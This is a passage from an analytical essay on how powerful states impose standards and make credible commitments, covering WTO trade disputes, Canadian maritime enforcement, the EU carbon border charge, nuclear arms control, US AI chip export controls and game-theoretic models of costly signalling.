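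At first the State Department applied the ban only to fourteen countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued. In December 1995 a US court ordered the government to extend the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which left every other exporter four months to adapt. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

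The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids most import bans, but Article XX makes exceptions, including one for conserving exhaustible natural resources. Under the article's opening clause, a state using any of these exceptions may not apply its measure as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". The United States proposed the exceptions in 1946 without any such limits. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that governments often misused health rules to protect their own producers, and Britain drafted the limiting words.

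### Why the United States lost in 1998

The WTO's Appellate Body decided *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (WTO, 1998) in two steps. It first found that the ban fell under the conservation exception. The judges called the law "in principle" even-handed because American trawlers had to protect turtles too.

The judges then asked how the United States had applied the rule. American lawyers argued that a genuine conservation goal could also justify treating countries differently. The judges disagreed, because the opening clause would then add nothing. A state with a sincere and lawful aim can still abuse the exception by how it treats others.

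The judges objected mainly that the United States required every exporting country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. In practice, US officials ignored anything else a country did to protect turtles. They even barred shrimp caught by boats using approved excluder devices if the boats fished in the waters of an uncertified country. The judges found this difficult to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles, and inferred that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its rules.

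That inference is reasonable, but it does not suggest that the motive was commercial protection. The worldwide ban resulted from an environmental group's lawsuit. Someone who cared only about turtles might also refuse the catch of a boat that avoids harming them, because otherwise a country could sell that catch to Americans while the rest of its fleet kept drowning turtles.

The United States had also negotiated with some exporters and not others. It concluded a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas in 1996, but proposed nothing to the four complainants until after the ban applied to them, and then did little more than exchange documents. The judges took the treaty as proof that the United States could have tried to reach agreements with other countries before imposing a ban, the most severe measure in trade policy.

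The fourteen western Atlantic countries had received more time and more help with the technology. India told the judges that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets to deal with. The United States said that its own court had set the deadline, but the judges held that a state is responsible for its courts as well as its ministers. They also criticised the certification procedure. A country got no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal, and it learned that it had been refused only when its name was missing from a published list.

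The judges ruled that the discrimination was both arbitrary and unjustifiable, so they did not need to decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The United States therefore lost without any finding that its concern for turtles was a pretext. The WTO's guide *Understanding the WTO* also says the United States lost because it discriminated, not because it sought to protect the environment. Many member governments were still angry. Raghavan (1998), in *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction*, reported that several accused the judges of exceeding their powers and deciding on political grounds.

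### What changed by 2001

The United States kept Section 609 and rewrote the guidelines for applying it.

| | Practice condemned in 1998 | Practice after the 1999 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programme required | Essentially the American one | Any programme of comparable effectiveness |
| Turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries | Kept out | Admitted |
| Negotiations | A treaty with countries in the Americas | Also talks with Indian Ocean and South-East Asian countries, which agreed a text in Malaysia in July 2000 |
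| Technical help | Mostly for fourteen countries | Training for any government that asked |
| Decisions | No hearing or reasons | Reasons, and a chance to reply before the final decision |

Malaysia challenged the revised ban in October 2000. It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before restricting imports. A duty merely to negotiate would be absurd, it said, because any country could then offer talks on its own standard, wait for them to fail, and impose the standard anyway.

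The judges rejected this argument in the second WTO appeal report. They required serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, comparable from one group of countries to another, but not a signed treaty. If they had required a treaty, any exporter could have blocked the ban by refusing to sign. Malaysia's worry is still fair, because outsiders find it hard to tell a serious offer from an insincere one. The panel that first heard the challenge had partly addressed this worry by making its approval conditional on the United States continuing to negotiate while the ban was in force. According to a WTO summary, members adopted the rulings on 21 November 2001.

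This panel also took up the question left open in 1998 and required the United States to show that the ban was not a disguised restriction. The panel concluded that it was not. American shrimpers also bore the cost of the devices, and the government now accepted other methods and taught foreign crews to comply, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to shelter its own shrimpers from competition.

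The two rulings together give a four-part test for a state that imposes a standard on outsiders:

- Serious negotiation: has it sought agreement with everyone affected, on comparable terms?
- Equal treatment: has it given them similar time and help, and does it bear the same burden itself?
- Flexibility about means: does it accept other methods that achieve the same result?
- Due process: does it hear those affected, give reasons and allow review?

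Outsiders can check most of these without knowing anyone's motives. A state that profits from its measure can still pass the test, as it can under the "proper purpose" criterion for the use of force. But the test does not address unequal power. The United States could press Malaysia by closing its market, while Malaysia could hardly have changed American fishing law by refusing American shrimp.

### Canada's Arctic pollution law

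States were acting alone in this way decades before the shrimp dispute. Boisson de Chazournes (2003) cites a research paper from the early 1970s in which the lawyer Richard Bilder noted many such measures. Canada adopted one of the best known.

In 1969 an American tanker, the *Manhattan*, sailed through the Northwest Passage to test a route for Alaskan oil. A spill in icy water would be very hard to clean up, and the voyage worried Canadians who regarded the passage as theirs. In 1970 Canada's parliament passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act, which let the government set standards for ships within 100 nautical miles of its Arctic coast and turn away ships that did not meet them. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said Canada was answerable to all mankind for the Arctic's ecology.

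The United States objected that Canada had no right to regulate the high seas alone, and feared that other coastal states would follow. Canada added to the suspicion by widening its territorial sea from 3 to 12 miles at the same time, which brought part of the passage under its control, and by withdrawing its consent for the International Court of Justice to hear disputes about the Arctic law. It said it withdrew consent because international law had not caught up with the danger. That may have been true, but a government that knew it was overreaching would also have avoided the court.

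Canada then negotiated with the United States and the Soviet Union at the UN conference on the law of the sea, which led to Article 234 of the 1982 convention. The article lets coastal states make and enforce pollution rules for ships in ice-covered waters up to 200 nautical miles offshore, twice the distance Canada had claimed. The rules must not discriminate and must take account of navigation and the best scientific evidence. In 1985 Canada dropped its objection to the court's jurisdiction.

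Several things made the agreement possible. Canada asked for a power that every state with an icy coast could use, and the Soviet Union had the longest such coast. Few other countries had much to lose, because hardly anyone sailed there. Canada also accepted limits that its own law had lacked. The agreement covered pollution but not sovereignty, so the United States still rejects Canada's claim that the Northwest Passage is internal water. States that share a rule may also still suspect each other of using it for power. Russia now relies on Article 234 to control shipping along its own northern coast, and the United States has protested that too.

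### The seizure of the *Estai*

On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, boarded it and took it to Newfoundland. The boat had been fishing for Greenland halibut about 245 nautical miles from the coast, beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. Canada said it was saving one of the last commercial fish stocks in the area, and the European Union called the seizure piracy.

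The danger of overfishing was real. Canada had closed its own northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock collapsed. The regional fisheries organisation had capped the 1995 halibut catch at 27,000 tonnes and given the EU about 3,400. The EU used its right to object and set itself a quota of more than 18,000. Inspectors on the *Estai* reported undersized fish and a net with illegally small mesh.

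Canada did much worse on equal treatment. Its regulations of March 1995 singled out Spanish and Portuguese boats. In May 1994, the same week that parliament gave officials power to act on the high seas, Canada had also barred the International Court of Justice from hearing disputes over such action. Spain sued anyway, but in 1998 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the seizure was lawful.

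The two sides settled in April 1995, agreeing to put independent observers on every boat and setting new shares of the halibut catch. Canada dropped its case against the *Estai* and removed Spain and Portugal from its regulations. In August, a UN conference that had begun two years earlier adopted a treaty on fish stocks that cross the 200-mile line. It lets members of a regional fisheries organisation inspect each other's boats on the high seas, but a boat's home country remains mainly responsible for punishing violations.

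Canada therefore got stricter enforcement, but not the power to seize foreign fishing vessels that it had used in the confrontation. Countries whose fleets fished far from home had far more to lose from seizures by coastal states than from inspections under joint rules. The confrontation may have sped up the treaty, but the talks were already well advanced.

Hakimi (2014) defends such acts more broadly in *Unfriendly Unilateralism*, arguing that states that do not want regulation can block any process that needs their consent, so pressure from outside that process, sometimes even unlawful pressure, may help to create law. In Hakimi's example, some governments imposed sanctions on Iran that went beyond what the UN Security Council required, and in June 2010 the Council authorised many of the same steps. The legal scholar Nico Krisch had already questioned such reasoning. Krisch accepts that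 a dominant state may reach a good goal faster than equals who must agree, but holds that this alone does not justify giving up a system based on equality. The *Estai* case suggests that an act can help to produce a shared rule even when other states reject the claimed right to carry it out.

### The European Union's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emit. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported from January 2026. According to *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the stated aim is chiefly to prevent carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries with weaker climate rules and the emissions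 continue there. Preventing leakage also keeps factories in Europe, so a government could want the charge to protect the climate or to protect its steelmakers.

The calculation is meant to treat European and foreign producers alike. Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. European mills still receive some free emission allowances, say for 1.3 tonnes. A European mill then pays for the other 0.7 tonnes, or €56, and an importer of foreign steel with the same emissions pays the same. The 2023 law phases out the free allowances by 2034, when each would pay €160. If the foreign mill had already paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer would deduct €20.

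Opponents say that charging every country the same carbon price is unfair. Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly called carbon border taxes "discriminatory", according to S&P Global. Under the UN climate treaties, rich countries that caused most past emissions are supposed to do more than poor ones. *Europe Is Embracing Green Protectionism* (2026) objects that rich countries promised to help poorer ones cut emissions and are penalising them instead. The 1998 shrimp ruling gives this argument some legal support, since the judges held that ignoring differences between countries can be discrimination. The burden also falls on some rich countries, as S&P Global lists Canada with Brazil, South Africa and Turkey as the countries most exposed.

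The charge gives factories more flexibility than it gives governments. A mill can pay less by cutting its emissions in any way, but the EU deducts a government's carbon price only if firms have actually paid it. India instead has a trading scheme that gives companies credits for cutting emissions below a set level, and Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, doubt that the EU will have to count it. The EU can answer that any emissions the scheme prevents will lower the charge anyway, but Indian firms could still bear the cost of a national climate policy without receiving a deduction for it.

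Das (2026), in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reports on the costs and reporting duties that small Indian steel exporters now face. An importer without verified emissions figures must use default values set by the EU. Established firms can handle the costs and paperwork more easily than small ones, and critics make the same complaint about AI safety rules. In 2025 the EU exempted anyone importing less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. This released about 90% of importers while keeping about 99% of the emissions covered, but it doesn't help an Indian workshop that sells through a large importer.

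The EU designed the charge alone and began to bargain over it later. In August 2025 it promised the United States that it would work on further flexibility. Giving flexibility only to the United States would have repeated the American mistake of accommodating some exporters and not others. When the EU and India concluded a trade agreement in January 2026, the EU promised India any flexibility it gave another country. This reduces the risk of unequal treatment, but it guarantees India nothing unless another country receives flexibility.

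The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes tensions over the charge at the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, where there were calls for a permanent forum on such measures. It also describes an opportunity for countries with cheap renewable power, whose low-carbon steel or hydrogen could gain an advantage in Europe. The climate benefit depends on how exporters respond. Triantafyllou's *Developing-country exporters and rich-country environmental standards* gives the example of a steelmaker in Gujarat, which could buy cleaner machinery, sell less to Europe, or ship the same steel elsewhere. If most firms shipped elsewhere, the charge would protect European mills but do little to reduce emissions.

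Russia brought the first WTO case against the charge in May 2025. In its complaint, quoted by Trade Treasury Payments, Russia says that the EU acted "under the pretext of climate policy". Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the default values, the method of calculating emissions and the verification rules among Russia's targets. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that Russia also challenges the free allowances as a banned export subsidy. The EU decides which industries need these allowances partly by how much they trade, including how much they export. But imports count too, and the judges would first have to agree that a free allowance is a subsidy.

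The EU refused even to hold consultations. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), its diplomats said that Russia could not expect to use WTO rules to gain better access to the European market while it waged war on Ukraine. They told other members that the charge was "non-discriminatory and even-handed", but declined to discuss its details under an agenda item that Russia had requested. The war may justify refusing to bargain with Russia, but it is not a response to the objections that India and China have raised themselves.

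The WTO set up a panel on 25 September 2026 over the EU's objection. The panel's ruling may not settle the matter, because the losing party can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. The EU has supported an interim appeal system, but that binds only the countries that join.

European governments are discussing whether to widen the carbon border charge. Moreschi and Medinilla, in *CBAM turns inward*, expect negotiations on an extension by the end of 2026. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reported in November that opposition was growing abroad while the EU retreated from some of its own climate policy. Whether the EU withdraws its free allowances on schedule will be an important sign of its motive. Withdrawing them would make its own steelmakers bear the full carbon price along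 with their foreign competitors. If the EU keeps them and still charges importers in full, the accusation of protectionism will be much harder to answer.

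## Safety plans that leave their author ahead

Plans to control dangerous weapons often raise the same doubt about timing as the EU's free allowances for its own steelmakers. The state proposing the limit already has the weapons that others would have to forgo, and it offers to give them up later or not at all. Other states then suspect that the plan is meant to preserve that state's lead.

### The Baruch Plan

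In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control the technology. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for the authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and to license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could make bomb material in dangerous quantities or do research on atomic explosives. The mere existence of a suspicious plant outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

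Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing penalties in atomic matters. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge once an "adequate system" of control was working effectively. Baruch did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate. He also made the American contribution subject to US constitutional processes, so the Senate could have refused it.

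Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Sources differ on whether the three months would run from the convention's signing (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946, in a cable sent home that evening) or from its entry into force (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A committee would work on inspection and sanctions, each country would set its own penalties, and the veto would remain.

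Both plans promised a world without atomic bombs. They differed in what each side would have if the agreement collapsed after the first steps.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's order | Bombs, factories and new knowledge of Soviet uranium | A large army, and an atomic programme with fewer secrets |
| Gromyko's order | Factories and know-how, but no bombs | A large army, and an atomic programme still mostly hidden |

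The order of steps could matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both governments value the finished agreement at 10. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union loses 5 if the Americans quit early, so it should join only if it thinks the chance that they will finish is above one in three. Under Gromyko's order, the United States loses 20 if the Soviet Union keeps building in secret, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of Soviet compliance is above two in three. Each government could therefore want the finished agreement and still reject the other's order. If they split the exchange into small matching steps, so that neither could lose more than 2, each would need only a slightly better than one-in-six chance that the other would comply.

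Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn at that point and lost little.

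The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, the American draft on which Baruch built, would have spread the authority's reactors and plants among countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement failed. Baruch kept that idea, but gave the authority a smaller role and put far more weight on punishment.

The Americans also had a protective reason to keep their bombs for a time. Their army was demobilising quickly, and OSTI's *international control* says they believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. A government that wanted to dominate would have kept its bombs too, so the delay in giving them up was weak evidence of motive. Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto is harder to explain. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council's rules said, so the demand had little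 practical use, and the Soviet Union was sure to resent it.

Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN General Assembly in October that the Baruch Plan was a device to keep the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Moscow then softened its own proposal. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for special inspection bodies. When the commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote gave Moscow some reason to expect that other members would usually outvote it in an authority without a veto.

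A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a better order could reassure a government that is willing to disarm.

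### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative. A shield can make a first strike more attractive, even if it is meant only for defense. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 300. The shield is of little use against a full attack, since 700 get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 800, the shield can stop all 200 that remain.

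Reagan offered to share the technology, including at his meeting with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Gorbachev feared this first-strike advantage and did not believe the offer, according to the Nuclear Museum. When Reagan repeated it at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for oil wells or dairies.

Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share the missile shield, but a later president would have had a strong reason to keep the design secret, because anyone who received it would learn the shield's weaknesses. Gorbachev was being asked to give up missiles in return for technology that did not yet exist, and people other than Reagan would decide whether to hand it over.

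At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons but could not agree on Reagan's proposed missile shield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, both sides would have kept the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for ten more years. The Soviet Union wanted to confine work on such systems to the laboratory, while the United States insisted on a right to develop and test them. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on an agreement about the shield, and the two leaders signed one that December. Each side destroyed missiles while the other's inspectors watched, so neither had to rely on a future government to share its technology.

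### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Baruch Plan would at least have ended with no state holding nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, set no date for its nuclear-armed members to disarm, yet about 190 states have joined it.

Under the NPT, only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the IAEA. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology are supposed to help the rest. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

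India refused to join the treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough that the treaty would let it keep its weapons while barring India from having any. India tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998, after which Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh objected that the treaty divided countries into haves and have-nots. The division depended on when a country had first tested a bomb, so a have-not could not change its status by acting responsibly.

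Most governments did not share India's position. They had little prospect of matching the superpowers and worried more about their neighbours. For a state with no bomb and several neighbours capable of building one, their inspected promises not to do so could be worth more than its own freedom to build. West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection. Some countries wanted reactors, and the superpowers pressed others to sign, so membership does not prove that governments thought the treaty fair.

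The countries without bombs also improved the terms. The treaty drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967 had no article on disarmament, and Mexico and others pushed for one. West Germany and Italy resisted a permanent treaty, and the final text provided for a decision after 25 years on whether to extend it. To answer the complaint that inspections would burden only other countries' industries, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. His offer did not affect American bombs, but it removed a commercial advantage that the United States did not need for its security.

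In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely, so those without bombs could no longer use its approaching expiry as leverage. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have theirs. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the five has joined it. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, at American urging, agreed to trade with India although it had never joined the NPT. India gained much of the treaty's civilian benefit while keeping its bombs, which was hard to explain to countries that had given theirs up.

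### American controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips used to train AI models, along with equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department said China could use such chips for advanced weapons, surveillance and other abuses of human rights. Unlike Baruch, it did not offer to give up anything in return.

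Officials described the purpose in two ways. Three weeks before the 2022 rules, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In April 2023 the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said that such measures were not meant to gain a competitive economic advantage or hold back China's modernisation. The two statements are consistent if the United States wants the lead only for military security. But a Chinese reader could hardly see where such a policy would stop, because the same chips are used in weapons research, hospitals and online shops.

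China's foreign ministry said that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 China's leader, Xi Jinping, accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". China also complained to the WTO, and the United States answered that the WTO should not review matters of national security. A sincere government might give that answer, but it left no outside judge to decide whether the controls served security or commerce.

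The later history of the rules complicates both accounts. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made slightly weaker versions for China, and the US government restricted those too in October 2023. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration stopped sales of another such chip, the H20, then allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25%. A government would not normally take a share of the revenue from a chip it considered too dangerous to sell, and it would not have allowed the sales at all if it were determined to hold China back whatever the consequences.

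Washington changed course again on 16 November 2026 with a rule requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Chinese firms had been training models by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power now have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally cancelled a Biden-era global licensing scheme that the Commerce Department had declined to enforce since early 2025.

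American companies that run data centres in the five countries do not need the new licence. The exemption has a security reason, because Washington can supervise its own firms more easily, but it also helps those firms win customers from local rivals. The department's statement, quoted in *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), combined the two aims in one sentence, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to stop others from using sensitive technology against US security. Online retailers and social media companies are also exempt, which fits a narrow security purpose better than a wish to cripple the Chinese economy.

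Two days later, news came that Nvidia itself had stopped selling AI chips to China, although it had permission to sell them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

### What the controls achieved

The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main supplier of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was shipping millions.

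US export controls on chips have not kept Chinese developers from building strong models. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025 on about 2,000 of the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Smuggling helped other developers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while a Biden-era rule went unenforced. Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced with free access to chips, so estimates of the lead the controls preserved are guesses.

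China also tried to protect itself by putting more state money into chipmaking and restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need. Beijing had already been seeking its own chip industry well before 2022, and the controls sped up that effort. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale again. They said they worried about hidden security flaws, but they also had reason to fear depending on a supplier whose government had changed its mind within months.

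The controls have strained talks on AI safety without preventing them. When American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, but it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

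In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". The two announcements are otherwise nearly identical, and neither mentions chips. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

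Washington issued its November rule three days before the two presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The new restrictions evidently did not stop China from talking, though talking commits it to little.

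### Seeking cooperation while keeping the controls

Some people want the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping the chip controls. They argue mainly that a lead gives developers time for safety work. If American developers are twelve months ahead and need nine months to make a new system safe, they can stop for nine months and still be in front. With a lead of only six months, they would have to choose between safety and first place. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

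The argument fails if safety work takes much longer than the lead lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects safety to require many years of slower progress and thinks the American lead is nowhere near that long, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Lifland would therefore have the United States pause its AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

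A pause would be a credible signal because it would require a sacrifice, but it would also be risky, since China could use the time to catch up. Keeping the controls during the pause would reduce that risk but make the pause less convincing.

A lead also improves safety only if its holder uses the extra time to make AI safer. An American company that slows down may lose its place to another American company long before China overtakes either. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. An official in Beijing could fairly ask when the United States would start using the time the controls were supposed to provide.

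The opposing argument is that the controls would keep China from believing an American offer to cooperate. If both countries agreed to limit AI development while the United States had far more chips, the agreement would preserve the American lead. China would have to believe that the United States, after wanting the largest possible lead, now wanted only safety. China would also expect the United States to keep the controls after China had slowed down.

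The Cold War is a partial answer to this. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and in the same decades they signed the NPT and several arms treaties with Moscow. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would install its own. Rivals can share such a safeguard because it makes accidents less likely without making the other side's weapons more powerful. They might also be able to share methods for detecting deception by AI models and warnings about terrorists who misuse those models.

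The precedent is weaker for limits on AI capability. The superpowers had roughly equal forces when they capped their missiles in 1972, and the export controls did not determine who could have missiles. Chip controls do affect who can build the most capable AI. The United States might have to ease them in stages as China opened its data centres to inspectors, and the order of steps would matter, as it did in 1946. If China later expelled the inspectors, the United States could not take back the chips. The United States could instead let Chinese firms rent computing power in data centres outside China, and cut off access if inspections stopped. But that would leave China dependent on American goodwill, and the rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of access.

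## How a powerful actor can bind itself

If the United States promised to rent computing power to Chinese firms, it would have less reason to keep that promise as its lead in AI grew. This is the commitment problem again, and the stronger country can try to solve it by limiting its own future choices. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered how the United States could make its threats to fight for distant interests believable after 1945. His answer was that it should make backing down impossible or very damaging to itself. A state might use the same method to make a promise not to attack believable.

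### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer a loss only if they break their word, or sink costs, by taking a loss at once. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differ both in when the actor takes the loss and in whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

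| Signal | When the actor pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Running that base year after year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if the state fights as it threatened to |

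Most real signals combine several kinds. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which would be expensive to maintain, and moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantanamo base. The evacuation made the threat to fight more believable because it reduced the losses the United States would suffer in a war, even though it did nothing to help win one.

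Quek tested the four signals separately on 1,707 Americans in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened war over a disputed territory, and that its signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds of signal made the threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiment tested threats, so it is only indirect evidence about promises of restraint.

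### Why paying to look harmless fails

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, state A expects to gain such an advantage and is either aggressive, meaning it would profit from using the advantage, or restrained, meaning it would get nothing from doing so. State B cannot tell which type A is. After seeing A's signal, B either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A decides whether to dominate it.

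Suppose that war would leave each side 20 worse off, and that domination would gain an aggressive A 100 and leave B 200 worse off. A restrained A would pay up to 20 for peace, because all it gains is avoiding the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 100. Both types would pay 15, so B would learn nothing from that payment, and only an aggressive A would pay 50. This is the reverse of the earlier Bayesian example, in which protective actors accepted the feature more readily. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A pays them whatever it does with its power.

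A penalty that A pays only if it dominates B works differently. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A gains nothing from betrayal, so both types make the promise and keep it. B can then rely on the promise without knowing which type it faces. A deposit that A recovers by behaving well has the same effect and must also be worth at least 100.

The promise would also reveal A's type only if an aggressive A refused to make it and accepted war. Patell and Guest show that this can happen only if an aggressive A also dreads leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up. With these numbers, the dread would have to be worth at least 20 and the penalty at least 120.

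### Growing power and changing aims

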